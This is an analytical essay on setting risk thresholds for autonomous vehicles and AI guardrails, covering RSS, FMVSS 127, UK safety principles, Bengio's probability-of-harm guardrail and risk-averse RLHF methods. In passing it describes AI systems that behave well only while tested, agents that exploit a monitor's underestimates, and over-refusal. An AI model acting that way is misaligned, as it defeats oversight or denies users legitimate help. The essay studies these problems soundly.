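Seven months before the crash, the driver-assistance company Mobileye had proposed a stricter way to decide when a car is safe. Its engineers' paper, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), rejects the obvious alternative of counting accidents. Human driving leads to a fatal accident about once in a million hours, and the engineers expect society to demand that machines be a thousand times safer. Testing whether a car meets that standard would take about a billion hours of driving, or thirty billion miles, and the test would have to be repeated after each change to the planning software.

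They also reject a pure worst-case measure, because no action can guarantee that a car surrounded by other vehicles won't be hit. Their rule, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), considers only the worst behaviour within stated limits. They base it on the duty of care in tort law: a car must never cause an accident and must leave enough room for other drivers' reasonable mistakes, but it must not drive so defensively that it blocks traffic.

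For one car following another, RSS gives a minimum distance:

d = v₁ρ + aρ²/2 + (v₁ + aρ)²/(2b₁) − v₂²/(2b₂)

Here v₁ is the speed of the following car and v₂ that of the car ahead. The response time is ρ, and a is the following car's maximum acceleration during that time. The minimum braking that the following car can be relied on to apply is b₁, and the maximum braking of the car ahead is b₂. The first two terms are the distance the following car covers before it starts to brake. The third is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then, and the last is the braking distance of the car ahead. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

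Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (45 mph), with a response time of 1 second, acceleration of 2 m/s², own braking of 4 m/s² and braking ahead of 8 m/s². Then:

d = 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres

If the designer assumes that the driverless car brakes at 6 m/s², the third term falls to 40.3 metres and the distance to 36.3 metres. The speeds are unchanged, and both results are worst cases.

| Assumptions | Required distance |
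|---|---|
| As in the first example | 56.5 m |
| Own braking of 6 m/s² instead of 4 | 36.3 m |
| Braking ahead of 10 m/s² instead of 8 | 61.5 m |
| No acceleration during the response time | 45.0 m |
| Response time of 2 seconds instead of 1 | 91.0 m |

The formula contains no probabilities, so the bounds determine its risk attitude. Whoever sets them decides which events are too unlikely, or too unreasonable, to plan for. The last row also shows that under RSS, a car that waits an extra second to rule out a false alarm, as Uber's did, must keep another 34.5 metres away.

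Bounds that are too cautious or too lax can both harm people. If every car is 5 metres long and keeps a distance of 56.5 metres, a lane carries about 1,170 cars an hour at this speed. At 36.3 metres it carries about 1,740, so the more cautious assumption delays everyone else on a busy road. But if a car keeps 36.3 metres, worn tyres reduce its braking to 4 m/s², and everything else goes as badly as the formula allows, it hits the car ahead at about 28 mph. RSS does not count this harm, because braking that weak is outside the bounds.

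Mathematics can't determine what the bounds should be. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover to show that cars following the same-lane rule do not collide within the model, but the proof doesn't establish that real tyres will achieve the assumed braking. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as drawing a line between acceptable assertive driving and unacceptable aggressive driving, and says both notions depend on what a particular society accepts. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues themselves wrote that the bounds should come from discussions with regulators.

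RSS would not have fixed the main fault in Tempe either. A rule about distances works only if the car can identify what is in front of it and predict roughly where that object is going. The Mobileye paper treats sensing errors as a separate problem, with its own validation method.

### The US braking standard

Congress ordered a standard for automatic emergency braking in 2021. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed one in June 2023 and issued it in May 2024 (*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). The standard, FMVSS 127, requires new light vehicles to warn of a forward collision and to brake automatically for vehicles and pedestrians. According to AftermarketNews' *NHTSA Issues New Standard for Automatic Emergency Braking*, automatic braking must work at any forward speed above 6.2 mph when a collision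 is imminent. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) gives the upper limits as 90 mph for a vehicle ahead and 45 mph for a pedestrian.

To pass the braking tests, a car has to avoid hitting a test vehicle or a pedestrian dummy in a range of scenarios. The NHTSA rule also includes two tests for false activation, in which the car drives over a steel plate like those that cover trenches in roadworks, or between two parked cars. The system must not add braking of 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) or more in either test, so a manufacturer cannot pass by making the brakes react to everything.

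However, two scenarios are a weak check on needless braking. A car that made one needless emergency stop every 10,000 miles would almost certainly pass both. Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year, so if every car had that fault, there would be over 300 million such stops annually. The standard sets a demanding minimum for braking when it is needed but leaves manufacturers much more freedom over how often their cars brake needlessly.

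This balance is not yet in force. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed to move the deadline for major carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031. The change is not final, despite the title of the agency's announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. The public has 60 days to comment once the proposal appears in the Federal Register. In preliminary tests, the systems in 2025 models struggled to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light. Herzberg was crossing at night in front of a car travelling at about 44 mph, so the proposal would give carmakers more time to meet the requirements in conditions much like those in which she died. NHTSA also asked for data on false-positive braking and the dangers of unexpected braking, so it may revise the requirements on false positives too.

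Carmakers and safety groups have both tried to influence the rule. After manufacturers and others petitioned for changes, NHTSA clarified the warning signals and corrected a pedestrian test in November 2024, but denied other requests. The carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked a federal appeals court to review the rule. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that by April 2026, litigation and a regulatory freeze had left manufacturers unsure whether and in what form the rule would take effect. In its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026), Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the extension "an unnecessary delay".

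The dispute is mostly about how well automatic braking must work. Twenty manufacturers have fulfilled a voluntary promise to fit it to nearly all vehicles up to 10,000 pounds, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026).

FMVSS 127 doesn't cover the rest of a driverless car's behaviour, such as how it predicts where a pedestrian will walk. The Unified Agenda, the US government's list of planned rules, includes a request for comments on how to assess automated driving systems. The NTSB is investigating a 2026 collision in which a driverless Waymo car hit a student, who reported minor injuries.

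### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 starts from a general standard of driving instead of a set of track tests. It requires the government to publish a Statement of Safety Principles, which officials will use to decide whether a self-driving vehicle may go on the roads. *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), by the law firm CMS, explains that the principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The principles must also aim for safer roads overall than there would be without the vehicles.

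The government published ten draft principles in June 2026. They cover matters such as anticipating hazards, protecting vulnerable road users and behaving predictably, according to the *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) by ITS UK, a transport technology association that supported the draft. The principle of predictable behaviour gives officials a reason to object to needless braking, since other drivers struggle to predict a car that stops for no visible reason.

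Anyone could respond to the consultation, and the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) told members of the public that they did not need technical expertise to do so. According to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026), the department had already collected evidence in the summer of 2025 and commissioned research on what the public means by "safe" and by "careful and competent" driving. People who might be hit by these cars therefore had a more direct say than taxpayers had in the EU's consultation on bank capital. They could comment on the principles, but not on the software settings that will implement them.

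The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and the principles are still a draft. According to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026), a summary of the minister's letter to Parliament's Transport Committee, the full framework is due in late 2027. Officials will also use the principles to evaluate each fleet's performance every year, so a developer's choices will be checked both before and after approval.

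No calculation is needed to show that Uber's 2018 software would have failed the British standard. Careful drivers know that people sometimes cross the road outside crosswalks. In a night-time test at the crash site, a police officer driving slowly could see a colleague standing in for Herzberg from 637 feet (194 metres). But the standard gives engineers much less help in choosing settings. It doesn't specify how many needless stops are acceptable to prevent one death, or whether to assume braking at 4 or 6 m/s².

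The requirement for safer roads overall is easier to measure, but it works like an expectation and can hide who bears the harm. Suppose self-driving cars cut annual deaths among car occupants from 100 to 60 while deaths among pedestrians rose from 20 to 30. Total deaths would fall from 120 to 90, so the requirement would be met even though more pedestrians died. Officials could object only by using the separate principle on vulnerable road users.

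## Guardrails that estimate the probability of harm

A car's emergency brake has to predict how a few objects will move over the next few seconds, but an override for a general-purpose AI agent has to predict what will follow from an email, a payment or a change to a program. People who have seen the same evidence may disagree about those consequences. To account for this disagreement, one line of research proposes an override that uses many theories of how the world works, calculates the probability of harm under each, and blocks an action if the combined estimate is too high.

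Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his co-authors argue in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that testing an AI system before release is not enough. Tests cover only a sample of situations, attackers may try things the testers didn't, and the system may recognise a test and behave well until it is over. They therefore want a guardrail to check each action when the system proposes it. So far the guardrail exists only as mathematics and small simulations, so its settings have not yet harmed or inconvenienced anyone.

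### Many theories and one threshold

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) introduces the idea with a committee. Its members hold different theories of the world that fit the evidence equally well, and one unknown member is right. A majority vote on whether an action is dangerous may overrule that member, but if the committee adopts the forecast of its most worried member, the true risk cannot be higher than the forecast.

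In practice some theories fit the evidence better than others, so the guardrail gives each theory a weight:

1. The designer gives every theory a starting weight, called its prior probability.
2. After each observation, the system multiplies each theory's weight by the probability that the theory gave to that observation. It then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. For each proposed action, the system calculates the probability of harm under each theory. Harm either happens or it doesn't.
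4. The system combines these probabilities into one estimate and blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold, C.

Step 4 contains the choice of risk measure. The designer can average the probabilities, using the weights, or take the highest probability that any plausible theory gives. Suppose an agent wants to run a command that empties a folder, and four theories remain:

| Theory | Weight | Probability of harm |
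|---|---|---|
| The folder holds only temporary files | 70% | 0.1% |
| Somebody may still need a few of the files | 25% | 2% |
| Another program depends on the folder | 4% | 30% |
| The folder links to the live customer database | 1% | 90% |

The weighted average probability of harm is 2.7%, so a guardrail that uses the average would allow the command at a threshold of 5%. A guardrail that uses the most alarming theory's estimate, 90%, would block it. But almost any action has a high probability of harm under some theory, so a guardrail that always used the highest estimate would block nearly everything, and the designer needs a rule for which theories to ignore.

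### Which theories count as plausible

The rule in the paper ranks the theories from the heaviest to the lightest. A theory is plausible if its weight is at least a fraction κ of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it:

theory n is plausible if wₙ ≥ κ × (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

In the example, the third theory has a weight of 4% and the first three together have 99%, so the third theory is plausible at any cutoff κ up to about 4%.

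| Cutoff κ | Plausible theories | Highest probability of harm | Verdict at C = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | The first | 0.1% | Allow |
| 10% | The first two | 2% | Allow |
| 2% | The first three | 30% | Block |
| 0.5% | All four | 90% | Block |

The evidence and the threshold are the same in every row, yet the estimate varies by a factor of 900.

For any given set of plausible theories, this estimate is a coherent risk measure, because it is the highest expected harm over a set of probability distributions. At a cutoff of 100% it is the expected harm under the theory with the most weight, and as the cutoff falls towards zero it approaches the worst case over all the theories. The estimate can be less cautious than the average. At a cutoff of 10% it is 2%, below the average of 2.7%, because the average includes the two alarming theories that the cutoff excludes. A designer who switches from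 the average to the maximum for safety could therefore end up with a laxer guardrail.

The maximum also differs from CVaR in that it adds weight to bad outcomes only where the theories disagree. If every theory gives an action a 1% chance of doing harm, the maximum is 1% at any cutoff, whereas CVaR at a tail level of 5% treats the chance as 20%. The maximum can therefore change the ranking of actions even for yes-or-no harms, where choosing between expectation and CVaR is equivalent to choosing a probability threshold. Suppose all four theories give a second command a 4% chance of harm. The second command is then riskier than the first by the average (4% against 2.7%), but the first is much riskier by the maximum at a cutoff of 2% (30% against 4%). No change to C would reconcile the two rankings.

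### The guarantee and its conditions

The paper's main result, Proposition 4.5, gives conditions under which the maximum never underestimates the risk. Let P* be the starting weight of the true theory and δ the chance of failure that the designer accepts. If κ is less than δ × P*, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any plausible theory

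This holds at every step and for every action, so δ covers the whole run and not just one decision.

The proof relies on a bound on how far chance observations can lower the true theory's weight. The probability that the weight ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. If the true theory starts at 1% and δ is 5%, its weight has at least a 95% chance of never falling below 0.05%. Any theory whose weight is at least the cutoff κ is plausible, because the sum in the cutoff rule never exceeds 1. If κ is below 0.05%, the true theory therefore has at least a 95% chance of always staying in the plausible set, and while it is there, the highest risk estimate in the set is at least as high as the true risk.

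The observations don't have to be independent, which matters because an agent's actions affect what it observes next. For independent observations from an unchanging source, the paper also proves a simpler bound, which uses the theory with the highest product of weight and harm probability. This bound holds only after enough observations, and the theorem doesn't specify how many.

Both results require the true theory to be among those the system considers, with a starting weight above zero. Nobody knows P*, so the designer has to choose the smallest starting weight worth protecting. To protect a theory with a starting weight of one in a million, with δ at 5%, κ must be below one in 20 million.

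*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique on an online forum, objects that the guarantee does not hold at all if the true theory is missing from the system's list. Checking that it is included would mean checking that the system's model of the world is good enough to predict harm, which is much of the original safety problem. The objection is right about the theorem, since any list of theories about an open-ended world is likely to be a simplification. The guardrail might still work well without the theorem, but the case for using it would then depend on test results, as it does for any other monitor.

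Even when the conditions hold, the theorem limits only the probability of harm, not the harm itself. An action with a true risk of 4% may pass a 5% threshold, and on average one in 25 such actions will cause harm. Guarantees about the harm caused by an agent's executed actions require other methods.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and his co-authors tested the guardrail on a "bandit", a standard problem named after slot machines, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between arms with unknown payouts. Their bandit has ten arms, and each arm has a random subset of ten possible features. A hidden list determines which features add a point to an arm's average reward, and random noise makes each reward vary. Each of the 1,024 possible lists is a theory, and all the theories start with the same weight.

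If a reward exceeds a limit, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The limit is the average reward the best arm is expected to have, about 4.1 points. An arm whose average equals the limit has a 50% chance of causing an explosion, and an arm whose average is 1.28 points lower has a 10% chance. The arms with the highest average rewards are therefore the most dangerous. The researchers compare this to a company whose profits conflict with safety.

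An episode lasts at most 25 steps and ends early if the guardrail rejects all ten arms. Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes for each setting and compared four guardrails.

| Estimate that the guardrail compares with C | Deaths and rewards |
|---|---|
| The true probability of harm, which no real guardrail could know | Almost no deaths when C was low enough, but many at C = 10% |
| The weighted average over all theories | No deaths at low C; frequent deaths at higher C, with generally lower rewards than the guardrail that knew the truth |
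| The maximum over plausible theories | With κ near 1, few rejections and frequent deaths; with κ near 0, few deaths and little reward because it rejected almost every arm |
| The harm probability under the theory with the highest product of weight and harm probability | About as cautious as the maximum with a low κ |

With intermediate values of κ, the maximum performed much like the average. It sometimes led to more deaths and lower rewards than the average did, and sometimes the reverse. The experiment therefore gives no clear reason to prefer the maximum based on performance alone.

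The maximum adds the guarantee, but in this experiment the guarantee requires a very cautious guardrail. With 1,024 equally likely theories and δ at 5%, κ has to be below one in 20,480. All the theories are then plausible before the first step, including the one in which every feature adds a point. Under that theory, any arm with three or more features, which describes about 95% of arms, has more than a 10% chance of exploding. A rough calculation suggests that in more than half of all episodes, all ten arms would be too dangerous at C = 10%, and the guardrail would end the episode before the agent acted.

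The researchers also compared the maximum with the true risk in 10,000 episodes without a guardrail, in which the agent chose arms at random and explosions did not end the episode. With a high κ, the maximum overestimated the risk more often than the theorem guarantees. But it was usually too low for arms with a true risk of 50%, and the overestimates came from less dangerous arms. A developer who published only the overall share of overestimates could therefore make a guardrail look cautious even if it usually underestimated the risk of the more dangerous actions.

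### Small risks add up

The guardrail that used the true risks rather than estimates still allowed many deaths at C = 10%, because risk accumulates over repeated actions. If each of 25 actions has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%. The table gives the same calculation for other limits, assuming that every action carries the full permitted risk and that the risks are independent.

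| Risk per action | Chance of harm in 25 actions | Chance of harm in 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 22% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 2.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.25% | 9.5% |

Most agents would not use the full allowance every time. But if risky actions bring higher rewards, as in the bandit, an agent that seeks rewards will tend to choose actions just below the limit.

To keep the total risk below 10%, the limit per action would have to be about 0.4% for 25 actions and 0.01% for 1,000. Another solution is a running risk budget, from which the override subtracts the estimated risk of each action it allows. The budget limits the total risk even when the risks are related, provided the estimates are not too low. It also lets an agent use most of the budget on one valuable but risky action. But the override may block an action late in a task that it would have allowed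 at the start.

Someone also has to decide when the budget resets. If it resets with every task, a company that runs 100 tasks a day gets 100 budgets a day, and a third party exposed to all of those tasks gets little protection.

### Scientist AI as a guardrail

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) makes the guardrail part of a larger proposal to build a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict events but have no goals of its own. One of its uses would be to check the actions of AI agents.

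The proposal applies the same method to safety rules as to theories of the world. The guardrail generates plausible interpretations of a rule, estimates the probability that an action violates at least one of them, and blocks the action if that probability exceeds a threshold. This can be much stricter than using only the interpretation the action is most likely to violate. Suppose a rule against "sharing customer data" has ten plausible interpretations, and the action has a 2% chance of violating each, always in different circumstances. The highest probability for any single interpretation is 2%, but the probability of violating at least one is 20%. A guardrail that generates more interpretations will therefore block more actions, even if its threshold stays the same.

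The designers would use a stricter threshold when the neural network's estimate is uncertain. The guardrail would also reject requests whose premises are contradictory or nearly impossible, because probabilities calculated from them are unreliable. After a rejection, it could pass the decision to a human or use a simpler AI with narrower abilities. Until a full Scientist AI exists, the designers suggest adapting existing language models to do the checking, which they acknowledge are not perfectly reliable.

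Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, work out the mathematics of the predictor at the centre of this system. Their guardrail checks the predictor's own answers, because releasing a forecast can also do harm. It compares the probability of harm if the system releases the answer with the probability if it abstains:

added risk = log-odds of harm if released − log-odds of harm if withheld

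The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), and a negative result counts as zero. The guardrail withholds the answer if the added risk reaches a threshold.

Measuring risk in log-odds already builds in an attitude to risk. An answer that raises the probability of harm from one in a million to two in a million adds 0.69 to the log-odds. An answer that raises it from 40% to 55% adds only 0.61. A threshold of 0.65 would block the first and allow the second, although the second adds 150,000 times as much expected harm.

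The paper also limits all probabilities to a range that excludes values very close to 0 or 1, because log-odds are infinite at 0 and 1. If the designer set the lower end of this range at one in 100,000, both probabilities in the first case would count as one in 100,000 and the added risk would be zero. This numerical setting can therefore determine whether the guardrail reacts to very rare disasters.

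A separate, system-wide threshold limits how much the whole deployment may add to the log-odds of harm, compared with a system that never answers. Bengio and colleagues warn that many individually acceptable answers could have a large combined effect. For example, if 1,000 answers each added 0.01 to the log-odds and the increases added up, the total would be 10. That would multiply the odds of harm by about 22,000 and turn a one-in-a-million risk into a 2% risk. They suggest dividing the system-wide limit between answers, either equally or through a running budget, but leave open how the limits should change over time and whether the budget should reset.

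The paper's main theorem doesn't determine these thresholds. It bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, one whose answers would break the system-wide limit despite the guardrail. The bound is the share of dangerous predictors among those with similar training scores, multiplied by the largest factor by which training could increase that share. Neither number can be computed directly in practice. The theorem also doesn't cover deliberate misuse or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power.

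### When stopping is dangerous

Comparing an answer with abstention makes sense if abstention is safe. The 2026 paper states this assumption and says that the threshold needs a separate analysis when abstention carries risk, and that an agent needs a conservative default action. The problem did not arise in the bandit experiment, because the agent lost only future rewards by stopping.

Suppose a driverless car is about to hit a pedestrian. Carrying on has a 95% chance of causing serious harm, swerving onto the pavement has a 90% chance, and braking has a 5% chance. A guardrail that allows any action less risky than carrying on would allow swerving, even though braking is far safer. A guardrail with a fixed limit of 1% would reject both swerving and braking, so the car would carry on by default. To choose braking, the system has to compare all the available actions, including doing nothing.

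The same difficulty arises with chatbots. The paper's example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, where the harmful event is severe harm to a certain number of users who were healthy at the start. Withholding a doubtful reply may well be safest for those users. Withholding it could be dangerous for someone already in crisis, but the guardrail would not count that harm because the definition excludes that person.

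### Reducing excessive caution

The 2024 paper lists excessive caution as an open problem. Some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. The guardrail can also prevent such theories from being ruled out, because the agent never takes the blocked actions and so never collects evidence that they are safe.

The paper suggests having a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour. In the folder example, suppose a human expert runs the same kind of command three times without harm. The theory that another program depends on the folder gave each of these outcomes only a 70% chance, so it loses about two thirds of its weight. With a cutoff of 2%, the theory no longer counts as plausible, and the estimate of the probability of harm falls from 30% to 2%, which is low enough for the guardrail to allow the command.

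Mentors are much less useful against theories of rare disasters. A theory that predicts harm 1% of the time loses only 1% of its weight with each safe demonstration, so it takes about 70 demonstrations to halve that weight. The demonstrations also carry the action's real risk, and the mentor's judgement is the only protection during them.

Other open problems concern computation. A computer can calculate the weights of 1,024 theories exactly, but a realistic system would have far too many theories for this. The researchers hope to train neural networks to estimate the weights and to find the alarming theories quickly. They also suggest using partial theories, similar to the stories people tell about what might go wrong before a dangerous decision. But a neural network makes mistakes, and an agent might learn to propose actions whose risk the network underestimates. A safety margin would protect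 against some of these mistakes but cause more over-refusal.

### Who would choose the settings

The papers discuss how to use the thresholds in much more detail than who should set them. In the 2024 experiment, the researchers treat C and κ as values to vary, and the paper leaves the definition of harm to future work. The 2025 proposal describes a guardrail that allows or blocks actions "based on our risk tolerances", without identifying whose. The 2026 paper calls the choice of harmful event a normative decision that humans should make. It has the designer fix the system-wide threshold and gives users and third parties no role in setting it.

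Leaving everything to the designer would recreate the situation in Tempe, where Uber chose the settings and its car killed a pedestrian. A regulator could set C instead, but this would achieve little if the developer still controlled the other settings. In the folder example, a developer facing a legal limit of 5% could get the command approved by raising κ from 2% to 10%. Giving the alarming theories lower starting weights could have the same effect and would be harder for an outsider to notice.

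A regulator could prescribe κ for guardrails, much as bank regulators prescribe some inputs to banks' internal models, but it could hardly write out a list of theories about the world. It could test a guardrail's estimates on actions of known risk, and check the most dangerous actions separately because the bandit experiment found the worst underestimates among them.

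## Language models and phone agents limited by average harm or by the worst cases

Bengio's guardrail would check the outputs of a finished AI system. Developers can also train a system to produce fewer harmful outputs. This too requires a risk measure, because they have to decide which mixture of good and bad outputs to accept. Researchers have tried both approaches on small language models and on agents that operate a phone. Their experiments give some idea of what is lost by limiting the worst cases instead of the average harm.

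### Training with a limit on average harm

Developers commonly refine a language model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns from their choices to give each answer a score, called its reward. The language model then learns to produce answers with high rewards. If one reward covers both helpfulness and harmlessness, training the model to be more helpful may lead it to give more harmful answers, and it may refuse more requests if trained to be more harmless.

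Safe RLHF, which Josef Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, separates the two goals. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, describe how it works. A reward model scores each answer's helpfulness, r, and a cost model scores its harmfulness, c. Training then looks for the most helpful model whose average cost stays within a limit, d:

maximise E[r], subject to E[c] ≤ d

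Training maximises the average of r − λ(c − d), where λ is a weight on harm that adjusts during training. By choosing d, the developer decides how much average harm is acceptable.

An average can hide rare, severe outputs, especially because this cost model gives safe answers negative scores. Suppose the limit is 0 and two models each produce 1,000 answers.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Costs | 1,000 answers at −1 | 990 answers at −3, 10 answers at 100 |
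| Average cost | −1 | −1.97 |
| CVaR of the worst 5% | −1 | 17.6 |
| CVaR of the worst 1% | −1 | 100 |

Both models pass, and Model 2 looks safer on average, although one in 100 of its answers is severely harmful. Its very safe answers offset the ten harmful ones in the average, but they don't reduce the harm to the people who receive those ten.

Part of the problem is that the scale can give harmless answers negative scores. If every harmless answer scored zero, the averages would be 0 for Model 1 and 1 for Model 2, which is the right order. The negative scores also invalidate the simple link between CVaR and the expectation for rare harms, which holds only when harmless cases score zero.

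The cost model can also be wrong about which answers are harmful. Pandit and colleagues asked for help with a novel in which a character picks a lock. The reply was that this isn't realistic without a lockpick, and that the character should call a locksmith or wait. Safe RLHF's cost model scored it 0.80, which counts as unsafe. It also marked as unsafe a refusal that called social engineering "dangerous and unethical". Pandit and colleagues blame the model's sensitivity to certain words and its training on comparisons. Five answers have five labels but form ten pairs to compare, so a harmless answer that is repeatedly ranked as less safe than other harmless answers can end up with a harmful score.

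Switching to a tail measure such as CVaR would not fix this and might make it worse. If harmless refusals have some of the highest costs, CVaR would train the model to avoid them as "worst cases". Pandit and colleagues train their cost model on plain safe or unsafe labels. Their method still limits only average harm, because they think a limit on every possible answer would make training brittle.

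### Training on the worst answers

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) replaces the average with CVaR. The method generates a batch of answers and ranks them by reward. Training starts with the whole batch and gradually narrows to the worst fraction, because a model that saw only failures at first might never learn what a good answer looks like. The method needs only one reward model, whereas Safe RLHF needs separate reward and cost models.

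They tested the method on two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, which had to continue film reviews in a positive tone and online comments without toxicity. In the GPT-2 results they show, the method did better than ordinary RLHF, particularly on the most negative and toxic prompts. The opening of one review called a film awful and its plot stupid, and had a sentiment score of −2.99. Ordinary RLHF's continuation scored −1.50, and the risk-averse model's scored +0.69.

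The risk-averse model scored higher, but its text made somewhat less sense. When a negative review ended with "The acting", the model continued "was fantastic and I loved", which would be useless to someone who wanted help finishing that review. The method also uses its data less efficiently, because at a tail level of 10% the model learns from only one of every ten answers it generates.

In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) report results for this kind of training at several tail levels. They used Pythia-70M, a tiny language model by current standards, and measured the average score over the worst 20% and the worst 80% of answers. Higher scores are better in every column.

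| Training | Safety, worst 20% | Safety, worst 80% | Film reviews, worst 20% | Film reviews, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.83 | −2.38 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| On the worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| On the worst 50% | 5.75 | 9.10 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| On the worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |

On the safety task, training on the worst 10% made the bad answers much better without making the rest worse. The same training may involve a trade-off on film reviews, where the score over the worst 80% fell from 0.89 to 0.79, but this drop could easily be chance because the standard deviation across five runs was about 0.25. The safety score measures only harmlessness, so the table doesn't show whether the safest model was still helpful.

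The two papers also define the tail differently. Chaudhary and colleagues take the worst answers across all prompts, while Liu and colleagues take the worst answers to each prompt and then average over prompts. That averaging can hide a single dangerous prompt. If the worst-case cost is −3 for 999 prompts and 100 for one, the average is about −2.9.

### Limiting the whole distribution

A developer could also require improvement across the whole range of harm. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares a new model with a reference model at each quantile of harm, such as the median and the 99th percentile. The new model "dominates" the reference if its harm is no higher than the reference's at every quantile.

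Full dominance is hard to enforce in training, so their method adds up the improvements and requires the total to reach a minimum, κ:

∫ w(q) × max(Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q), 0) dq ≥ κ, for q from 0 to 1

Q(q) is the cost at quantile q, and the weights w(q) reflect the developer's attitude to risk. With equal weights, every part of the distribution counts the same. Putting all the weight on the highest costs corresponds to CVaR, and the weights can also rise gradually as costs increase.

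This constraint is weaker than dominance because it counts improvements and ignores deteriorations. Suppose the weights are equal, κ is 10 (the value in the experiment), and training lowers the cost by 11 in 99% of cases but raises it by 500 in the worst 1%. The improvements total 10.9, so the model satisfies the constraint although its worst answers are much worse. Chittepu and colleagues say that the deteriorations typically shrink towards zero during training, but the constraint does not require this.

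The researchers trained versions of Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, and compared them with Safe RLHF, using the same reward and cost models. They also tested the models on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, where GPT-4o-mini judged which of two answers was less harmful.

| Training | Safe answers | HarmBench against Safe RLHF: won / tied / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning only | 55% | 11.5% / 20.4% / 68.1% |
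| Safe RLHF | 93% | – |
| Whole distribution, equal weights | 92% | 38.0% / 22.2% / 39.8% |
| Whole distribution, CVaR weights | 97% | 28.6% / 46.5% / 24.9% |
| Whole distribution, exponentially rising weights | 96% | 28.0% / 52.2% / 19.9% |

With equal weights, the new method did no better than Safe RLHF, so the improvement seems to come from giving more weight to the worst answers rather than from using the whole distribution. The CVaR version reduced unsafe answers from 7% to 3%, but safety was measured with the same cost model that guided the training. Its lead on HarmBench was under four percentage points, well within the variation between the three training runs.

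The CVaR version had a lower cost in the tail than Safe RLHF but a higher average cost, so a developer's choice between them would depend on whether they compared them by CVaR or by expectation. The CVaR version was also less helpful, with a lower win rate under the reward model. The version with exponentially rising weights was about as helpful as Safe RLHF and nearly as safe as the CVaR version. On this evidence, a developer can guard against the worst answers without losing helpfulness, provided the training still gives some weight to other answers.

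### Setting the risk level at the time of use

In all these methods, the developer fixes the attitude to risk during training. A hospital and a novelist using the same model get the same attitude, unless the developer trains a separate version for each.

Liu and colleagues show that the tail level can be set at the time of use. Their model receives the level with each prompt, and a small added network uses it to mix five sets of adjustments to the model's parameters. During training, the level varies among 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and the model learns to do well on the corresponding fraction of its worst answers.

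The researchers then tested risk levels that the model had not seen in training. At 20%, the adjustable model scored 8.54 on the safety task, against 8.58 for the best fixed-level models. At 80%, the scores were 9.19 and 9.21. The fixed-level models won 52% to 56% of comparisons judged by Gemma 4, another language model. The adjustable model needed only 1% more parameters and 8% more training time than a single fixed-level model. An untrained model given a description of the desired risk level scored only 0.98 at the 20% level.

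The strictest level used in training covered the worst 10% of answers, a much broader group than the rare disasters that motivate tail measures. A harm that occurs once in 10,000 answers would make up only a thousandth of that tail. The researchers repeated the tests with larger models of up to eight billion parameters, but even these are small compared with the leading models of 2026.

Liu and colleagues found no generally accepted procedure for choosing a tail level, and warn that someone could misuse an adjustable level to make a model less cautious. They want safety policies and access controls to limit the available range. In medicine, law and emergency response, they would restrict users to a tested range, log their choices, and add external filters and human oversight. The deployer or a regulator would then set the limits and the user would choose within them, much as Google lets developers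 change some of Gemini's filters but not others.

### Filtering answers after training

In *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) filter a model's answers without changing the model. They use a form of conformal risk control, a statistical approach that uses a sample of past cases to set a cutoff with a guarantee about future ones.

For each prompt, the language model produces several candidate answers, and an automatic scorer estimates how harmful each one is. The system may give any candidate that scores below a cutoff, and declines to answer if there is none. To set the cutoff, the developer collects human ratings for a sample of prompts:

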